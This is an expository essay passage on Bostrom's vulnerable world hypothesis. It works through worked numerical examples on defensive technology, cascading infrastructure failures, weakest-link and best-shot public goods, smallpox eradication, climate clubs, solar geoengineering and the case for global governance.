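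Companies may not supply enough of this protection on their own. In his notes on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nielsen says that Buterin and Bostrom both leave open how to make markets favour defensive technologies. Markets do favour safety when the danger is obvious to the buyer. After several crashes, sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. But a restaurant that cleans its air pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its customers would otherwise have gone on to infect.

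Governments solved a similar problem with fire by requiring safer buildings. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014, about 1.7 per cent of its GDP. Bostrom's Panopticon would cost a smaller share of world GDP. Nielsen also repeats a half-joking observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much per square foot as San Francisco property. Homes would not need to meet that standard, and a rich country could afford to make its buildings much safer if it thought the danger was serious enough.

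The main objection to relying on defences is that they have to cover every route of attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this is possible. They expect that if advanced AI spreads widely, it will reach some terrorists whom no threat of retaliation can deter, so defences must work against every weapon those terrorists could make. If defences stop 99.9 per cent of attacks by nine routes but only half of attacks by a tenth, an attacker who knows this will choose the tenth and have an even chance of success. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration could still avoid some of the risks.

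Nielsen considers an even worse possibility, a simple way to cause catastrophe that no defence can stop, which he calls a *dominant recipe for ruin*. His extreme example is an easy method of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he thinks is logically possible but implausible. The only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. He also worries that defences often require whole societies to cooperate, and that institutions change more slowly than technology.

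Defence can still make monitoring much easier. In the earlier example of a million capable actors, with a hundred attempts a century, the police had to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts. If a defence made 99 per cent of attempts fail even when the police missed them, the police would need to stop just under 90 per cent. They might do that by watching DNA suppliers and laboratories rather than everybody.

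### What if both sides invest more?

New technology often helps both attackers and defenders, and it isn't obvious who gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that rising investment by both sides often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if two countries have few soldiers, an invader can slip through gaps in the other's defences, but with enough soldiers the defender can cover the whole border.

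Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with the same chance of finding any particular flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 |
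| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 1 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 |

Better tools for finding flaws make this program less safe until each side can find half of them, and safer after that. The later gains depend on the program having a limited number of flaws and the defender repairing them promptly. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers could remain in danger long after the software company has found every flaw.

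The pattern may not hold in biology. The number of possible pathogens is enormous, and nobody can immunise eight billion people overnight. General defences such as clean air come closer to protecting against all of them, because they block a route that many different pathogens use, but they would not stop pathogens that spread in other ways.

### Societies that fail without an attacker

Even perfect protection against attack might not keep civilisation safe. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that technological progress can make societies so complex and interdependent that they eventually collapse, even without an attacker or an especially destructive invention. Companies and governments save money by removing spare capacity and relying on one another, which makes one failure more likely to cause others.

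In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees after a software fault had disabled an alarm in the control room. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. The software was itself a defence against attack, and the update did so much damage because so many organisations relied on it.

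Suppose a city needs 1,000 different services, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given week. The chance that at least one will fail that week is about 10 per cent. If every service has an independent backup, the chance that at least one service will fail along with its backup falls to about one in 100,000.

These examples don't show that collapse is likely. In 2003, power returned to most places within days, and airlines were flying again soon after the CrowdStrike failure. Connections can also make societies safer, since a country with a bad harvest can buy grain from abroad. Manheim's hypothesis is about what could happen if dependence keeps growing faster than the ability to recover, and nobody knows whether it will.

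Food stocks, spare transformers and hospitals that can work without the internet would help against this danger, while watching for terrorists would not. These preparations would also make it harder for an attacker to bring down a society by disrupting a few services, which is the last of Sotos's six worries. Spare capacity costs money every year, and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that doesn't, so governments may have to require it, as they require fire exits.

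## How many countries have to take part?

A government can require spare capacity, clean air or DNA screening only within its own borders. Whether that is enough depends on how its efforts combine with those of other countries.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways that efforts can combine. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the efforts of three countries, and X the protection they all receive.

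- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

| Efforts of the three countries | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
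|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5 and 0 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| 8, 5 and 2 (the third country starts to help) | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| 16, 5 and 0 (the first country doubles its effort) | 21 | 0 | 16 |

Cutting emissions is a total-effort problem, so a large coalition can achieve a lot even if some countries stay out. Preventing a single-actor threat is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can use the country with the poorest controls. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, since everybody can use the best one.

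All three kinds of protection are *public goods*, which benefit countries whether or not they contribute. This tempts each country to *free-ride*, leaving the work to others. Hirshleifer finds that free-riding tends to do less harm in weakest-link problems than in total-effort ones, and more harm in best-shot ones. A country that does less in a weakest-link problem lowers its own protection by as much as everyone else's, so it has a good reason to keep up its effort. He thinks this helps to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their part.

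In a weakest-link system, where everyone's protection depends on the country that does the least, no country gains by doing more than that one, so all of them may do very little. Varian shows that the country with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how much protection everyone gets. If costs vary, adding countries makes the system less reliable, because a newcomer may find the effort especially expensive.

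A best-shot problem is easy to solve when one country gains enough to pay the whole cost. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the polio vaccine as an example, because it was worth more to the United States than it cost. Suppose a vaccine costs $10 billion. If it is worth $12 billion to one country, that country will probably develop it. If it is worth $8 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion to three countries, together they would gain $7 billion by sharing the cost, but none of them will pay for it alone.

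### One state without controls

Bostrom argues that if a single malicious use of some biological technique could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens free to misuse it. A state might refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy. Even if that state were otherwise governed admirably, he would compare it to a "failed state" that shelters pirates and terrorists, although the risk to other countries would be far greater.

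A single country that fails to stop attempts can make a catastrophe almost certain, even if every other country stops them. Suppose people in three countries would make an average of 60, 30 and 10 attempts in a century, and any successful attempt would cause a catastrophe. If all three countries stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, the chance of a century without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent. If the third country stops none, that chance falls to about one in 24,000, and perfect policing in the other two would barely improve it.

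A lax state with very few capable actors is less dangerous if attackers stay in their own countries. If only 0.1 attempts per century would come from such a state, the world would still have about an 82 per cent chance of a safe century even if the state stopped none of them. But if a tenth of the attackers elsewhere moved there to avoid the police, we should again expect about ten successful attacks. The danger therefore depends on how easily people and equipment can cross borders.

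Bostrom's comparison with a failed state is still too harsh in one respect, because a failed state cannot control its territory, whereas this state has chosen not to watch its citizens, perhaps after a vote. It might be right to refuse, since its neighbours could be exaggerating the danger, and a powerful neighbour could use it as an excuse to interfere. More generally, Barrett argues in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that we can't presume giving up sovereignty would make the world better off. People and governments want different things, so a world government would inevitably favour some over others.

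These objections are little comfort to people in other countries if the danger is real. But they suggest that other countries should judge a state by whether it prevents attacks, not by whether it uses cameras. Bostrom would allow this, since he accepts any other mechanism that prevents misuse almost perfectly. A state could protect privacy at home and still strictly control its laboratories and DNA suppliers. With easy nukes, there might be no alternative to watching everybody, and the state would then have to choose between its citizens' privacy and other people's lives.

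### Reaching the last country with smallpox

Eradicating a disease is also a weakest-link problem, because travellers can carry it from the last infected country to the rest of the world. Until that country is free of the disease, the others have to keep vaccinating.

The campaign against smallpox only just succeeded. The Soviet Union proposed it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. Other members agreed, then contributed little money for years. Four earlier attempts to eradicate other diseases had failed or were failing, and WHO's director doubted that eradication was possible. In 1966 WHO's assembly debated a ten-year plan for three days and approved it with 60 votes, two more than required (Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*).

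D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, considered a reliable vaccine even more important than tracking down outbreaks. In 1967 perhaps 80 per cent of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard. The campaign helped laboratories in poorer countries make a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive tropical heat, and it adopted a forked needle that people could learn to use in 15 minutes.

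Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967 and in five by 1973. It was hardest to eliminate in the last few. In India, where outbreak reports arrived too late or not at all, 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village and eventually every house. Ethiopia was in a civil war, and officials in Somalia refused to report cases until the outbreaks had become epidemics. On 26 October 1977 health workers found the last naturally occurring case in Merka, Somalia.

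Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the benefits of eradication to the world were more than 400 times the costs. The campaign still struggled for money and very nearly failed, although in theory free-riding should not have been a problem. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and each potential donor could hope another would pay. Donors eventually gave $98 million and the affected countries spent $200 million, according to Global Policy Journal's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The United States, the largest donor, now recovers its contribution every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care.

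The last country where a disease remains may be able to eliminate it but have too little reason to. The review *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* points out that elimination may cost that country more than it gains, even though the world as a whole would benefit. Suppose elimination would cost the country $100 million and be worth $60 million to it, but $1 billion to everyone else. The other countries should then offer it more than the $40 million it would lose.

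The eradication of smallpox is an encouraging precedent for helping weak states, but preventing attacks is harder. Almost every government wanted to be rid of smallpox, and most of the work ended once it was gone. Laboratory controls have to continue indefinitely, and a government with few laboratories may see little benefit in them. Smallpox was also unusual among diseases. More than 30 years after its eradication, Henderson thought guinea worm was the only other disease that people could eradicate with the methods then available.

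### Why climate treaties attract free-riders

Cutting emissions doesn't require every country to take part, but it gives each one a stronger reason to free-ride. Suppose each of ten identical countries can cut its emissions for $2.5 billion, and each country's cut is worth $1 billion to every one of the ten. If they all cut emissions, each gains a net $7.5 billion, but a country that acts alone loses a net $1.5 billion.

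No world authority can force these countries to keep an agreement, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. With three members, each gains $0.5 billion. If one left, the other two would lose money by continuing to cut emissions, so they would stop, and the country that left would gain nothing. This treaty can therefore last. With ten members, if one left, the other nine would still profit from their cuts and would probably continue, so the country that left would gain $9 billion instead of $7.5 billion. Members of any treaty with more than three countries would likewise gain more by leaving, so only three of the ten countries end up cutting their emissions.

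Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, explains that the problem is making threats of punishment credible. Two countries that share a lake can each threaten to resume polluting if the other does. When many countries share the atmosphere, they would mostly hurt themselves by abandoning their cuts to punish one defector. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead with the agreement anyway.

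Trade penalties are a more credible threat. Suppose that staying out of the treaty saves a country $1.5 billion, however many members there are, and that each member's tariffs cost each outsider $0.3 billion. The hard part is getting the first six countries to join, because a smaller group can't impose a penalty larger than the saving. Three members, for example, could impose a penalty of only $0.9 billion. Once six have joined, the penalty is $1.8 billion, and the other four would do better to join as well.

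The economist William Nordhaus proposed such a *climate club* in 2015. Its members would agree on a carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his model, a low tariff sustained a large club when the carbon price was moderate, but was much less effective when the price was $100 a tonne. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy and social norms, notes that the threat of trade restrictions also helped the Montreal Protocol, the agreement against CFCs, to succeed.

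The European Union now has a limited version. Since 1 January 2026, its *carbon border adjustment mechanism* has charged importers for the carbon dioxide released in making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. In February 2027, importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports, at a price based on the EU's carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government can keep the revenue by taxing the same emissions itself.

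The charge is small at first because European producers still receive many of their permits free, and importers get a matching deduction. Suppose the EU's benchmark is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and an importer buys a tonne of steel whose production emitted 2 tonnes. In 2026 the importer can deduct 97.5 per cent of the benchmark and pays for about 0.54 tonnes, or €43 at a carbon price of €80. By 2034 there will be no deduction, and the charge at the same carbon price will be €160.

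This gives other countries much less reason to act than Nordhaus's tariff would. A country that sells mainly clothes or electronics to Europe is hardly affected by the charge. A steelmaker can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, without cutting any emissions. Exporting countries such as India and China regard the charge as protectionism, and they could retaliate. Barrett observes that enforcing trade rules can itself increase protectionism, because countries punish one another's violations by restricting trade.

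He suggests that agreements on technology might avoid some of these problems. Countries could jointly develop a cleaner way of making something and agree to adopt it. If the technology became more attractive as more countries used it, the remaining countries would eventually adopt it in their own interest, and nobody would have to punish them.

### When one country can cool the planet

Cutting emissions takes many countries, but a single country might be able to cool the planet. Large volcanic eruptions cool it for a year or two by putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Aircraft could release the same gas there. This form of *climate engineering* would change climate policy from a problem with billions of actors into one in which a single government might decide for everybody.

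Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme to halve the rate at which greenhouse gases add to warming would cost about $3.5 billion to prepare, including developing a suitable aircraft, and an average of $2.25 billion a year to run for the first 15 years. Dozens of governments and a few individuals could afford this. These figures leave out any harm the programme might do, such as changing rainfall in other countries.

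*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) calls this a *free-driver* problem. A free driver may do too much because action is cheap, unlike free-riders, who do too little because action is expensive. Suppose three countries want 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. The third can release enough aerosol to get its 1.5 degrees, and the others have no practical way to remove it. The largest effort determines the result, as in the best-shot formula, but here that effort may be bad for the other countries.

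The "unilateralist's curse" makes this worse, because the country that acts may be the one that most underestimates the side effects. But Weitzman's problem would remain even if every country judged the effects perfectly, because countries have different climates and want different temperatures.

In an earlier version of the article, Weitzman (2012) proposed that countries decide by a *supermajority* vote. In a simple version of the argument, suppose that a little too much cooling harms a country three times as much as the same amount too little. A further small step of cooling then benefits the world only if the countries that want it outnumber the others by more than three to one, so it should require more than three-quarters of the votes. In Weitzman's model, such a rule produces the best outcome for the world, but only if countries that lose the vote obey it, and a government facing a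 deadly heatwave or famine might refuse to.

Other countries would at least have time to respond. Smith and Wagner's programme would need about 4,000 flights in its first year and 60,000 in its fifteenth, so nobody could keep it secret. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, and a short programme would do little lasting damage if it stopped. Stopping a long one suddenly would be dangerous, because the warming it had offset would return within a few years. A country that objected to a long-running programme might therefore hesitate to shoot down the aircraft.

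Private companies have already entered the field. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons containing sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but after two launches in Mexico, the government announced it would prohibit such experiments. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and equipment to release them. It says it would work only with governments.

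Tennessee banned the release of substances to change the weather or climate in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows fines of up to $100,000 and up to five years in prison. Britain, by contrast, funded research in 2025 that included small outdoor experiments. No treaty specifically bans a country from cooling the planet.

A ban in Florida cannot protect the state from aerosols released elsewhere, because the wind spreads them around the world. Any one capable country could deploy climate engineering, so preventing it requires restraint from all of them. This makes prevention a weakest-link problem, but deployment requires a large fleet, so far fewer actors are capable of it than of building a home-made weapon.

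### Is strong global governance necessary?

Bostrom thinks general protection against dangerous inventions requires strong global governance as well as preventive policing. He says an authority that could overrule states would make his "safe first strike" scenario trivial to solve, because it could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. Such an authority could also compel states to police individuals or cut emissions.

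His best evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers knew they might destroy each other by accident, and getting rid of most of their weapons would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. An agreement can take years to negotiate, and one reluctant country can delay it, but a dangerous discovery might leave much less time.

The same record is a reason to doubt his remedy. If two governments could not agree to give up most of their own weapons, they would hardly have agreed to create an authority that could take them all. Bostrom mentions that one superpower might instead become strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency. That would avoid the need for agreement, but rivals who expected this would have a reason to attack first.

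A world government could also fail everywhere at once. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might end, because no independent country would be left to show a better way. A world government would be more remote from the people it governed, and they might not accept its authority.

Partial agreements avoid these dangers, and they are often enough for cumulative threats. For single-actor threats, a club of supplier countries can reduce the number of governments that must cooperate. Suppose each of the 193 members of the United Nations has an independent 99 per cent chance of maintaining adequate controls. The chance that all of them do is about 14 per cent. But if an attack requires equipment that only ten countries make, those ten can refuse to sell it to unsafe buyers, and the chance that all ten have adequate controls is about 90 per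 cent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of nuclear equipment, works this way. Such a club loses its value if a country outside it learns to make the equipment, or if attackers find a method that doesn't need it.

Assistance can help countries that want to maintain controls but can't afford them, as it did with smallpox. It does not help with a government that refuses, although trade penalties might. Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures, such as raising biosecurity standards around the world and checking biotechnology companies' customers more strictly. He warns that these measures cover only some possible inventions and may not work for long.

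They would not work at all against easy nukes, because every government would have to police the use of glass and metal. If easy nukes were discovered, Bostrom would probably be right that only strong global governance would be enough. His argument supports giving a world authority power only over threats that could devastate civilisation, so individual countries could keep control of schools, taxes and most trade. However, an authority able to overrule nuclear-armed states would be hard to confine to those threats, since no country would be strong enough to stop it from extending its powers.
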